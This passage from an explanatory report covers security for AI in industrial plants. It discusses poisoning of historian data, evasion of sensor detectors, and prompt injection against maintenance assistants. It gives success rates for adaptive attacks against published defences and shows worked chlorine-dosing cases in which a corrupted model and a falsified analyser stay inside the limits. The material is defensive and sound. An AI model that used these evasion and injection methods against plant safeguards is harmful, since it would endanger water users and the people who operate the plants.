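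Some surveys of AI in OT cover its use in cybersecurity rather than in process control. Nozomi Networks' *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026*, for instance, presents one by the trade publication Industrial Cyber. A plant can use AI to monitor its network without using any to control its process, so adoption in security does not show how many plants use a learned model to set doses or move valves.

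Attacks with serious public consequences are uncommon too. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* counted 57 worldwide in 2025, fewer than in 2024. Suppose, as a guess, that one in ten of the affected plants had an AI application that influenced the process, and that one in ten of the intruders at those plants tampered with it. That would produce only 0.57 cases a year worldwide, so several years without a public case would be unsurprising even if such attacks were quite feasible.

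Attacks may not stay rare, however. Waterfall Security Solutions attributes most of the fall to a decline in ransomware attacks, which it expects to be temporary, and reports that attacks by states and politically motivated hackers doubled. Waterfall is a security vendor and has an interest in predicting more attacks, but the August advisory also describes preparation for future disruption.

Poor detection is a plausible explanation because an attack on a model can look like an ordinary error. If a maintenance model misses a failing bearing, engineers may blame drift or bad training data and retrain it. They would discover falsified inputs only if they had kept the inputs and compared them with another source.

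The surveys show that many plants would struggle to do this. Only 13% of SANS respondents reported full visibility across IT and OT. According to Hinton, specialised OT detection platforms found 38% of reported incidents, IT perimeter tools 31% and human operators 20%. A network tool can spot an unfamiliar connection but may not flag a false turbidity value from a familiar sensor. An operator might notice cloudy water without suspecting that the dosing model caused it.

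Secrecy has the strongest numerical support. Thirty-four per cent of the survey's 696 respondents is about 237. If each had experienced only one incident, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime, the survey would contain about 170 disruptive incidents, compared with 57 in Waterfall's public worldwide count for 2025.

The two numbers are not directly comparable because they cover different periods, Waterfall counts only attacks with physical consequences, and several people from the same company may have answered the SANS survey. Some of the downtime may also have been brief. Even so, the gap suggests that most disruptions never become public, and there is little reason to expect companies to be more open about attacks on their AI.

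Theft is especially easy to keep quiet. Among SANS survey respondents who had an incident, the share that reported stolen intellectual property rose from 6% to 31% in a year. Hinton notes that SANS doesn't explain the jump. The stolen property could include process data or trained models, but the published results don't break it down.

The lack of public cases is probably due largely to attacks being rare, since few plants give AI direct control and attackers have easier targets. Still, the evidence that attacks go undetected or are kept secret is strong enough that a company shouldn't treat this lack as proof that its application is safe. A supplier's claim that nobody has ever attacked its product is persuasive only if the supplier can explain how it would know about an attack.

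### Who could run the plant by hand

If an attack affects both the AI and the central control system, the last fallback is for people to operate the equipment directly. Reports and articles about this often repeat the SANS survey's finding that only 15% of respondents could sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd found the figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition published a week after the survey.

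According to Zorz, SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control. Fifteen per cent of the practitioners said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% or so presumably answered no or did not answer.

Among respondents who gave a definite answer, about a quarter said their plants were fully capable of running by hand, so the survey does not show that 85% of plants cannot. The large share of "don't know" answers is itself a problem, because people who work in industrial security should be able to find out before an emergency. Christopher comments in the survey report that a plant is not capable of running by hand if it only assumes so and has not tested it.

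The question also describes a much worse situation than losing an AI application, because the PLCs, SCADA and alarms normally keep working when only the AI is unavailable. The 15% figure therefore doesn't measure how many plants could manage without their AI, and that share is probably larger. But operating the ENEOS column manually again would require about 192 rounds of valve adjustments in 48 hours.

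A 48-hour test may also be too short. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents put the facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. A plant with enough trained people to cover two days could run out of rested staff long before its computers were back.

Senior executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. Everyone who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage for a time with manual controls.

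The executives and practitioners answered different questions, so their answers don't directly contradict each other. Running a plant without its office network is much easier than running it without its SCADA system. SANS doesn't say how many executives answered, only that their sample was smaller than the main one. Little testing supports the executives' confidence, since only 14% reported routine technical tests of their defences.

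Organisations that practise their recovery plans seem to expect faster recovery. Twenty-seven per cent of all respondents believed they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 46% among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and fully include control systems in their business continuity plans. Only 16% of organisations fully include control systems, so the 46% comes from at most about 111 respondents. Well-funded companies may also be more likely both to run tests and to have good equipment, in which case the tests would explain only part of the difference.

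According to Zorz, 83% of the exercises in which teams talk through an attack require company IT security staff to take part, but only 58% require plant managers and frontline operators. An exercise without operators can test whether staff know whom to call, but not whether operators still remember how to set a chemical dose without the computer.

That knowledge may rest with very few employees. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

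Dependence on suppliers also constrains plants. SANS asked respondents what would happen if their company's main automation supplier disappeared overnight. Only 10% could operate indefinitely, and 58% would have to stop within a year. Replacing the supplier would take one to three years for 42% and three to five years for another 28%. An AI application from a different company makes the plant dependent on a second supplier, whose help it may need every time the model requires retraining.

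## Limiting what the AI can do to the plant

Some attacks will succeed even against a well-trained model, so a plant also needs features that limit the damage from a wrong output. These features help whether an attacker, drift or a mistake in the data caused the wrong output. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose owner has deliberately restricted its authority, its connections and the harm it could cause.

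### One-way and brokered data flows

Data only has to flow from the plant to a predictive maintenance model, not back to the plant's controllers, so engineers can connect the two through a data diode, such as a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who takes over the model's server can't send a command back because the link has no hardware for that direction. Engineers can also use a brokered connection, in which the plant pushes copies of its readings to an intermediate server and the AI application collects them there without connecting to the control network.

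CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer such designs to giving an AI system permanent access into OT, but they report no tests of these designs. A reviewer could run a basic test by trying to reach every controller from the AI server, then looking for connections that bypass the link, such as a supplier's modem or a maintenance laptop.

Neither design stops evasion or poisoning, since false readings pass through the link as easily as true ones. They don't prevent theft either, because the purpose of the link is to copy process data to a less protected network. A wrong output can also get back to the plant despite the diode if an operator reads a recommended set point on an office screen and types it into the DCS.

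An AI application that controls the plant directly can't rely on a purely one-way link. The dosing model at Hwaseong, for example, has to send its doses to the plant. Engineers can restrict this return path to a gateway that accepts one number for one set point and discards everything else.

### Permissions

An AI application should have its own account, with access only to what its task requires. A dosing model might read a dozen sensors and write one set point. Someone who stole its account could change that set point but couldn't reprogram a PLC or silence an alarm. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend that the plant's logs record the AI under its own identity, so that staff can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines.

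The permissions of an assistant based on a language model determine what an attacker can do through a successful prompt injection. An assistant that can only draft work orders can still draft a dangerous one, but a technician has a chance to reject it. A reviewer can test the permissions by logging in as the application and trying actions it should not be able to perform.

Permissions cannot block a harmful action if the application needs to be able to take that action for its work. They specify which set point the account may change, but usually not which values are sensible. They also tend to grow, for example when an engineer grants extra access during installation and nobody removes it.

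Engineers can reduce the number of things the model controls. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control of Chemical Processes* (2025) describes a learned program that chooses parameters for an existing operating recipe and for the plant's conventional feedback controllers, rather than operating the valves itself. At each step of the recipe, it supplies only the parameter that the step needs. The researchers wanted better and more understandable control, but the design also leaves an attacker with less to manipulate. The parameters need limits too, because a badly chosen one can still make a process unstable.

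### Bounds on a chlorine dose

A hard bound is a limit that the plant enforces regardless of the model's output. Chlorine dosing is a good example because too little or too much can harm people.

Suppose a waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour. Reactions with organic matter use up 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L), and the utility wants 0.7 mg/L to remain when the water leaves the works. The normal dose is therefore 1.5 mg/L. A learned controller proposes a new dose every five minutes, and a PLC applies two bounds before it passes the dose to the pump. (All the figures are invented.) The dose must stay between 1.0 and 2.5 mg/L, and it may change by at most 0.1 mg/L per step. If $p_t$ is the proposed dose and $d_{t-1}$ the previous one, the pump receives

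$$d_t = \min\bigl(2.5,\; d_{t-1}+0.1,\; \max(1.0,\; d_{t-1}-0.1,\; p_t)\bigr)$$

The PLC also switches from the learned controller to a conventional one if an analyser measures less than 0.3 or more than 1.2 mg/L of chlorine remaining in the treated water. The conventional controller uses fixed rules to set the dose from the water flow and the analyser reading.

Suppose an attacker corrupts the model so that it proposes a dose of 6.0 mg/L. Without bounds, the water would leave the works with 5.2 mg/L of chlorine. The bound on the value caps the dose at 2.5 mg/L, and the bound on the rate limits it to 1.6 mg/L in the first step. After 30 minutes the dose has risen to 2.1 mg/L, the analyser reads 1.3 mg/L, and the conventional controller takes over.

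This assumes the analyser responds immediately. If the water takes another 30 minutes to reach it, the switch happens after an hour, when the dose has already been at its maximum for ten minutes. The permitted rate of change therefore has to suit the measurement delay.

A slow rate also delays correct dose changes. If a storm washes organic matter into the river and the water starts using up 1.6 mg/L of chlorine, the old dose of 1.5 leaves none. The learned controller might correctly output a dose of 2.3 mg/L, but the actual dose would take 20 minutes to reach 1.9, the minimum needed to leave 0.3 mg/L in the water. The utility could permit faster increases when a separate sensor confirms that the river has changed.

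The bounds on the AI application's actions belong in the PLC or another device that the application can't modify. Training the model to avoid bad doses is not enough. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) simulates a water network in which keeping chlorine within its limits is one of five objectives, alongside low cost and smooth dosing, and the controller may inject anything from 0 to 10,000 mg/L. This setup is reasonable for research on learning, but it offers no protection if someone corrupts the controller. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, makes the same point about security software that learns, noting that a penalty during training discourages unsafe actions but doesn't block them.

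### Attacks that stay inside the bounds

An attacker who knows the bounds can stay within them. The table compares normal operation with four attacks on the same waterworks. All figures are in mg/L.

| Situation | Proposed dose | Dose delivered | True chlorine leaving | Analyser reading | Switch to conventional control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
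| Corrupted model, extreme dose | 6.0 | 2.1 after 30 minutes | 1.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Corrupted model, slightly low dose | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| Sound model, analyser reads 0.4 too high | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
| Corrupted model, analyser frozen at 0.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | No |

The slightly low dose breaks no rule at the works. But if half the chlorine disappears on the way to the most distant customers, they receive about 0.18 mg/L, which is too little if the utility's minimum at the tap is 0.2. Sensors in the pipe network could detect this. The simulated network in the chlorination study has 17 such monitoring points.

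When the analyser reads 0.4 mg/L too high, the model responds correctly to a false reading and lowers the dose until the reading returns to 0.7 mg/L. Switching to the conventional controller as a fallback would not help, because it uses the same analyser.

When the attacker controls both the model and the analyser, only the bound on the dose still works, because it doesn't depend on a reading. It keeps the chlorine at 1.7 mg/L instead of 5.2 mg/L. A utility should therefore set the bound by working out what would happen if every other safeguard failed.

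The PLC could also compare the dose with the reading. The difference is the amount the water appears to use up, normally 0.8 mg/L. With the false high reading, it falls to 0.4. If the PLC raised an alarm whenever the difference dropped below 0.5, an attacker could falsify the reading by at most 0.3 mg/L without triggering it. The most distant customers would then still receive 0.2 mg/L, the utility's minimum. Some alarms would be false, because the difference also changes when the river does, but an operator could check in a few minutes by testing a water sample by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sources, including their own senses.

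### The Simplex architecture

The safe dose depends on the condition of the water, which fixed bounds don't account for. The Simplex architecture checks a command by the condition it would leave the process in. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) gave an early description of it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted to make it safe to upgrade the software of a running plant. They describe a research department that had improved a process but couldn't get the change installed. The line manager refused to take the risk because the last modification to the PLC code had stopped the whole process and the technician who wrote the code had left.

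*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies Simplex, an architecture with three parts, to deep learning. A high-performance controller runs the process but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simple, well-understood controller can bring the process back to safety or stop it. A monitor selects which of the two is in charge.

Sha and colleagues divide the conditions of a plant into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and the hazardous states in between. The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to recover. Let $x_t$ be the condition of the process now, and let $R$ be the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still recover. If $f$ predicts the next condition, the rule is

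$$u_t = \begin{cases} u_t^{\text{AI}} & \text{if } f(x_t, u_t^{\text{AI}}, w) \in R \text{ for every plausible disturbance } w \\ u_t^{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_t^{\text{AI}}$ and $u_t^{\text{simple}}$ are the commands of the two controllers, and $w$ stands for influences such as a change in the river. As Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. It doesn't have to determine whether the AI's command is a good one. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight control software is new and complex. The aircraft should stay within the range that a second, simpler controller can handle. That controller is based on the control rules of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Crenshaw (2008) describes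 the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

Sha lists three conditions for this to work. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the architecture around it, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed. A supplier who installs the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback on one ordinary server would probably fail the first condition, since an intruder with full control of the server could change all three components.

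The 1995 report describes two demonstrations. In the first, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members inserted errors of their choice into the control software, and the control never became worse than before. In the second, three computers that checked one another withstood attacks by someone with full administrator rights on one of them. Sha and colleagues proved that the group replaces a misbehaving computer within twice the longest sampling interval after the problem becomes detectable. With readings every five minutes, replacement could take up to ten minutes.

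But the design depends on the computers observing the true state of the plant. If an attacker falsifies the analyser's readings, the monitor approves commands based on a false $x_t$, and having three computers does not help if they all read the same analyser.

More recent work calls this kind of protection run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that it is necessary because design and testing cannot guarantee that a learned component will meet only situations its developers foresaw. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested Simplex on a path-following mobile robot, first in two kinds of simulation and then on hardware. The robot remained safe both when the researchers introduced faults and when its main controller had learned by imitating examples.

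According to the same paper, the monitor will interrupt the learned controller more often than necessary if engineers can prove recovery only from a small set of conditions. One alternative is a safety filter, which corrects each command instead of switching controllers, but it has to solve an optimisation problem while the process runs and can make the commands oscillate rapidly. The switching rule has to suit each process, so a supplier can't simply reuse one from another plant.

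Testing a robot with faults that researchers introduced is different from testing a chemical plant under attack. The ENEOS column comes closest to an industrial test, but nobody has reported deliberately trying to defeat its limits. Ghanem's simulated factory included attackers, and a safety shield checked every action that the learned security software proposed. With this software, attackers reached the physical process in 3.3% of runs, compared with 24.7% under the factory's existing defences. But the same safety rules applied to all the defences in the comparison, so the improvement comes from the learned software and doesn't show how well the shield works.

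### Separate safety systems and fallback

Many hazardous plants have a safety system that is separate from ordinary control, with its own sensors, logic and valves. It has a narrow task, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure passes a limit. If an attacker made the AI raise the pressure past that limit, the safety system would still close the valve. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the strict standards for safety equipment, which is a good reason to keep learned models out of the safety system.

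The safety system is often less separate from the control system than it appears in drawings. The two may share a network or an engineer's computer, through which an intruder can reach both. In 2017, intruders put malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some of the controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, which prompted the investigation that found the malware.

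A safety system also covers only the hazards that its designers considered, and it needs a safe state to move the plant to. Closing a fuel valve makes a furnace safe, but closing the chlorine valve at a waterworks sends out undisinfected water. The utility would have to stop the supply as well, which it can do only for as long as its reserves last. For processes without a safe way to stop, Sha and colleagues provide a safety unit that keeps the process running under simple control. All communication between the new software and the equipment passes through this unit, so the unit can block the software.

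Fallback is meant to keep the plant running when the AI is wrong or unavailable. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional systems, and that the plant's safety and incident procedures include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. They also advise buyers to secure the right to disable AI features themselves. Without that right, an operator might have to ask the supplier to disable them during an attack.

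Switching controllers can itself disturb the process. Sha and colleagues avoid this by running the incoming software alongside the old, without using its output, until both have settled. A plant could likewise keep its conventional controller running alongside the AI, always ready to take over.

An attacker may also trigger the fallback. At the waterworks in the example, someone who can push the analyser reading above 1.2 mg/L can force the plant into conventional control whenever they like. This does little damage if conventional control works nearly as well as the AI, but at the ENEOS column it would mean a return to manual operation. Plants can measure the difference between the AI and its fallback by switching the AI off on an ordinary day, without warning the shift, and recording how well the process runs.

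### Whether operators catch wrong advice

Human approval stops an attack only if the person notices that the advice is wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested this with 56 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, the students had to identify it and order the right repair. Forty-two had an automated aid, and the other 14 worked alone. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

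In the main experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. Thirteen of the 14 who worked without the aid identified the same fault correctly. In earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

Laziness does not fully explain the students' errors. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the data they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but they spent less time on each item than the students who caught the mistake. So a log showing that an operator opened the right screens before approving a dose is weak evidence that they really checked the data.

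When the aid was right, it raised the share of correct diagnoses from between 81% and 86% to about 100%, so removing it would have caused other mistakes. Error rates were similar whether the aid only gave a diagnosis (43%) or also carried out the repair once the student approved (36%), though with 14 students in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

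People also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer. Even if all the remaining overrides had led to the right answer, people would have been right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. More detailed interfaces changed how often people agreed with the AI but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

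The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were misled by wrong advice in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the consequences worse, because performance dropped by more than the lack of time alone would explain. The luggage-screening study *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, which has the same main title as the work of Manzey and colleagues, found that time pressure made decisions worse. Automated advice reduced this effect only when people received it after making their own assessment.

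That last result suggests that operators could enter their own estimate before seeing the AI's recommendation. This is realistic for a switching decision made once a week, but hardly for a dose that changes every five minutes.

None of these experiments tested plant operators during an attack. An attacker can choose plausible advice and wait for a busy moment, so real operators might do worse than these figures suggest. But they might also do better, because they know their plant far more thoroughly than a student knows a simulator. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plant work affect trust in language models.

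A company can gather its own evidence of how its operators use the AI's advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports a study of 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. The researchers recommend testing how people respond when the technology performs well, moderately and badly. In a plant, that would mean occasionally inserting wrong advice during simulator exercises. This would also be useful training. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnosis without a proper check.

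### The dispute over direct control

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They also advise plants to limit active control by any kind of AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Companies that favour autonomous control, such as Yokogawa and K-water, can cite learned controllers that already run chemical processes and dose drinking water.

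The two sides barely disagree about language models. The controllers at ENEOS and Hwaseong are predictive or reinforcement-learning models with a narrow task, and none of them controls the plant's safety systems. Their record is not evidence that a language model could do the same work. The best evidence that one could is still Xia's small grid simulation, which combined language models with an outside check.

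The main disagreement is over whether a person should approve the actions of a narrow, bounded controller. The case for approval is that people can notice things the model's sensors don't measure, and that making decisions maintains their skills. But a controller that proposes a dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day. After weeks of correct proposals, an operator is unlikely to examine each one, and the experiments suggest that many would miss a serious error.

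For frequent, small and reversible adjustments, letting the AI act directly within hard limits seems easier to defend than requiring approval from operators who rarely check what they approve. This holds only if equipment that the AI can't change enforces the limits, at least one check uses a separate sensor, and the plant has recently practised running without the AI. Approval makes more sense for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as disconnecting a power line or changing a controller's logic, because the operator then has a reason to stop and time to consult another source.

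## Protecting the data, the model and its software

Hard bounds and a fallback limit what a wrong output can do to the plant. Other features protect the training data, the model file, its surrounding software and the live inputs, and are meant to make wrong outputs rarer or at least traceable. Researchers have tested consistency checks, robust training and defences against prompt injection, sometimes against attackers who adapt to the defence. But the case for access control, signed files and component inventories rests mostly on how they work and on official advice.

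### Historian access and provenance records

Poisoning through the historian is harder if few accounts can write to it. The program that collects sensor readings needs write access, but the AI application and the engineers who export data usually need only read access. Restricting read access also makes the data harder to steal. Staff can normally change these accounts while the process runs, though they may first have to find old programs that share a password. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise owners to keep training data under their own control and to find out how suppliers access it, especially from the cloud or from abroad.

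Access control doesn't stop false readings that arrive by the normal route. If an attacker falsifies a sensor's signal, the authorised program will store the false value.

A provenance record lists where each batch of training data came from, which period it covers, who exported it and what anyone changed afterwards. Engineers can compare it with the incident log before retraining and remove data from periods when the plant was under attack. This reduces the kind of contamination that *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested on SWaT data. After an intrusion, the record also shows which models were trained on suspect data. Keeping the record mainly takes staff time, since every manual export needs an entry, and many years of older data will have no record.

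### Checks before retraining

Before retraining, engineers can test whether the new data obey the physics of the plant. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* describes such a check for a group of water plants that train a shared anomaly detector without showing one another their data. For a tank, a simplified version of the rule is

$$r_t = \Delta L_t - \frac{\Delta t}{A}\,(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})$$

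where $\Delta L_t$ is the change in level over the interval $\Delta t$, $A$ is the tank's floor area, and $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows. In honest data, $r_t$ stays close to zero. Other rules link pumps to flow meters, since a running pump should move water and a stopped one should not. The check rejects a batch if more than 1% of its records break any rule by more than a set tolerance.

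The check rejected none of 25 genuine data sets. On SWaT and a simulated city network, it rejected every batch in which the researchers had made sensors and equipment disagree. It was less reliable on WADI, which lacks the meters needed for tank rules, and useless on a boiler and turbine testbed, where the software found almost no suitable rules.

In the harder test, an attacker controlled three of ten plants, knew all the rules and adjusted the poisoned data to satisfy them. On SWaT, 63% of these batches passed the check. But the adjustments also weakened the poison. Together, this weakening and the rejection of the other batches prevented 78% of the loss in recall on the targeted attacks (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). This figure may be optimistic, because the researchers expanded the set of rules from five to nine after the original five missed a long attack. With five rules, the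 check added no significant protection beyond the weakening.

Some of the adjusted data were also absurd. In one batch, a flow meter read minus 62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range check would probably have caught.

The same experiment shows why a good overall score doesn't prove that retraining was safe. Poisoning reduced recall on the targeted attacks from 19.8% to 13.3%, while the overall F1 score stayed at 0.77. A plant should therefore keep a fixed set of recorded or simulated attacks and test the retrained model on each one separately.

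A single plant could use the same kind of check on its own historian data. The check runs on stored records, so the process doesn't have to stop, and when it rejects a batch, engineers can see which rule failed. It can't detect genuine old data that an attacker has rearranged or presented as new, because such data are consistent with the physics. The plant would need provenance records to detect this kind of tampering.

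### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a plant detect changes made to a model file after its developer has finished it. The developer's software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint $H(m)$ of the file $m$, and uses a private key to turn it into a signature $s$. Before loading the file it received, $m'$, the plant's software calculates $H(m')$ and uses the developer's public key to check that it matches $s$. If someone has changed even one number in the model, the hashes differ and the check fails.

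Checking a file's digital signature can reveal tampering on the server or on the way from the supplier. As long as the signature method is sound and the private key stays secret, a valid signature proves that the file is the one the developer signed, but not that it is free of defects. If an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data before the supplier signed the model, the signature will still be valid. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the plant needs a list of the versions it currently accepts.

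The signature must also cover everything else that determines the application's behaviour. An intruder who can't alter a signed detector could still raise its alarm threshold in an unsigned settings file. An assistant's standing instructions and list of permitted tools need the same protection.

Checking a signature usually takes seconds, and the plant can do it while the old model is still running. Controllers too old to check signatures can receive models through a server that does. Operators need to know in advance what happens when a check fails. Keeping the last verified version in service is usually better than stopping the process, unless that version is suspect too.

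### Component inventories and updates

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components and their versions, which helps identify known faults in ordinary software. A plant whose inventory included LogixAI 3.01 could have matched it to Rockwell's advisory about the open database on the day the advisory was published. The inventory would not have helped before then, and it can't reveal poisoned data or a weakness to evasion.

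CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend asking suppliers for a software bill of materials (SBOM), but they report no measurements of how well this works. They note that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a buyer who also wants to know the base model, the training data and the date of the last retraining should ask for them. The agencies also advise owners to record which other components rely on the AI's output, so that staff know what else to check if it goes wrong. An inventory needs updating after every retraining so that it matches the model the plant is running.

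A plant can update its model securely by fetching a signed file through a route it controls and testing it on separate equipment before use. This is safer than letting the supplier change the live model through a permanent connection. At a waterworks, for example, a new dosing model could then run beside the old one for two weeks without controlling the pump. Engineers would compare the two models' doses, switch over at a quiet time and keep the old version ready.

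Trying an update on a second server first avoids a shutdown, but it requires the extra server and staff time and leaves known faults open for longer. The trial also won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears on ordinary days. A fault in the surrounding software that outsiders can already exploit may justify a faster update than a small gain in accuracy would.

### Robust training for sensor models

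In robust training, developers attack their own model, add the altered inputs to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain it. This usually gives only partial protection against evasion. In the simulated power grid of *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), an attacker who exploited lines without meters reduced a detector's recall to 0.26. Robust training raised it to 0.53, so the detector still missed nearly half of what it should have caught. Its score on data without evasion fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

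Those scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. In a test with fuller metering, evasion reduced macro-F1 from 0.97 to 0.33, even though the attacker used only physically possible readings. Smoothing, which adds random noise to the inputs and combines the resulting classifications, achieved 0.80 against an attacker who had adapted to it. But it also raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal time windows, or about 130 a day if each window lasted a minute.

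Training a model to resist one attack can make it worse at detecting others. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) tested detectors of malicious network traffic against packets designed to cause false alarms. After retraining, the detectors classified all these packets correctly, but their recall fell by 51% for port scanning (looking for open connections) and by 73% for attacks that insert database commands. A plant that retested the detectors only on the false-alarm packets would have missed this drop in recall.

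The benefit also depends on the model. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* found that retraining usually helps, but it recovered only about 6% and 11% for two simpler models based on decision trees. *A digital twin and deep-learning ensemble for cyber attack detection* reports a better result: a detector combined with a simulation of the plant caught 68.3% of attacks designed to evade it, compared with 28.4% for a standard detector.

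Retraining can run on a separate computer, so the process keeps running. Getting realistic attacks to train on is harder. Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, used a program that searches for varied ways to push a process into an unsafe state, then trained a detector on the attacks it had missed. The detector identified 89 of 103 test attacks on a simulated chemical plant and 38 of 44 on a real robot arm. The researchers ran more than 600 attacks, which no operator would allow on working equipment, so most plants would need a good simulator.

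Even a well-trained detector may fail against a patient attacker. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that many defences work mainly against attack patterns developers have already seen, not against someone who keeps probing the detector. It considers moving-target defence promising. In this approach, the operator makes controlled changes to the system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In a plant where every change needs testing, varying the detector is probably more realistic than varying the process.

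### Injection defences against attackers who adapt

Many tests of injection defences use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. Some of the defences were for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

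The table shows some of these results alongside two later experiments. The tests used different models and tasks, so the meaningful comparison is between the two columns in each row.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request after the document | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Training the model on known injections (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
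| The built-in resistance of seven recent models | 0.49% to 4.00% | 30.66% to 95.41% |
| Rules outside the model (Progent) | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Separate filters that look for injected instructions did little better. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested, but attackers still got past it 71% of the time. Filters can still stop careless attackers, but many successful injections looked like ordinary office procedure, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many harmless documents.

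*BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports figures for recent models when attackers had up to 64 attempts at each task. Attackers got Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, to give a wrong answer in 40.57% of the relevant tasks but to change something in an application in only 7.90%. This suggests that an attack on a maintenance assistant is more likely to produce a false pressure limit than an unauthorised work order, much as Watson and colleagues found with falsified documents.

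How well a model resists attack also depends on the AI the attacker uses. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 cooperating agents to search for text that would make a model use an unrelated tool. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with 150 attempts. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios, and in 66 when the attack had its full budget of up to 320 attempts. Three models whose weights anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each resisted in one scenario. A test result from last year may therefore overstate how well the same assistant would resist attackers who now use a better model.

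This test was severe because the researchers switched off the protections that Google adds outside the model, and the attacking agents received a score after every attempt. An attacker who inserts text in a supplier's manual usually can't see how the assistant reacts, but can practise on an identical copy if the plant uses a downloadable model.

Rules enforced outside the model have held up better so far. Ordinary software checks each action the assistant proposes and blocks it if the rules don't allow it, whatever the model has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Progent, which reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to the rules did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, and the difference between the two attacks may be due to chance. The evidence is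 thin because the test used one small, old model and a single handwritten attack template.

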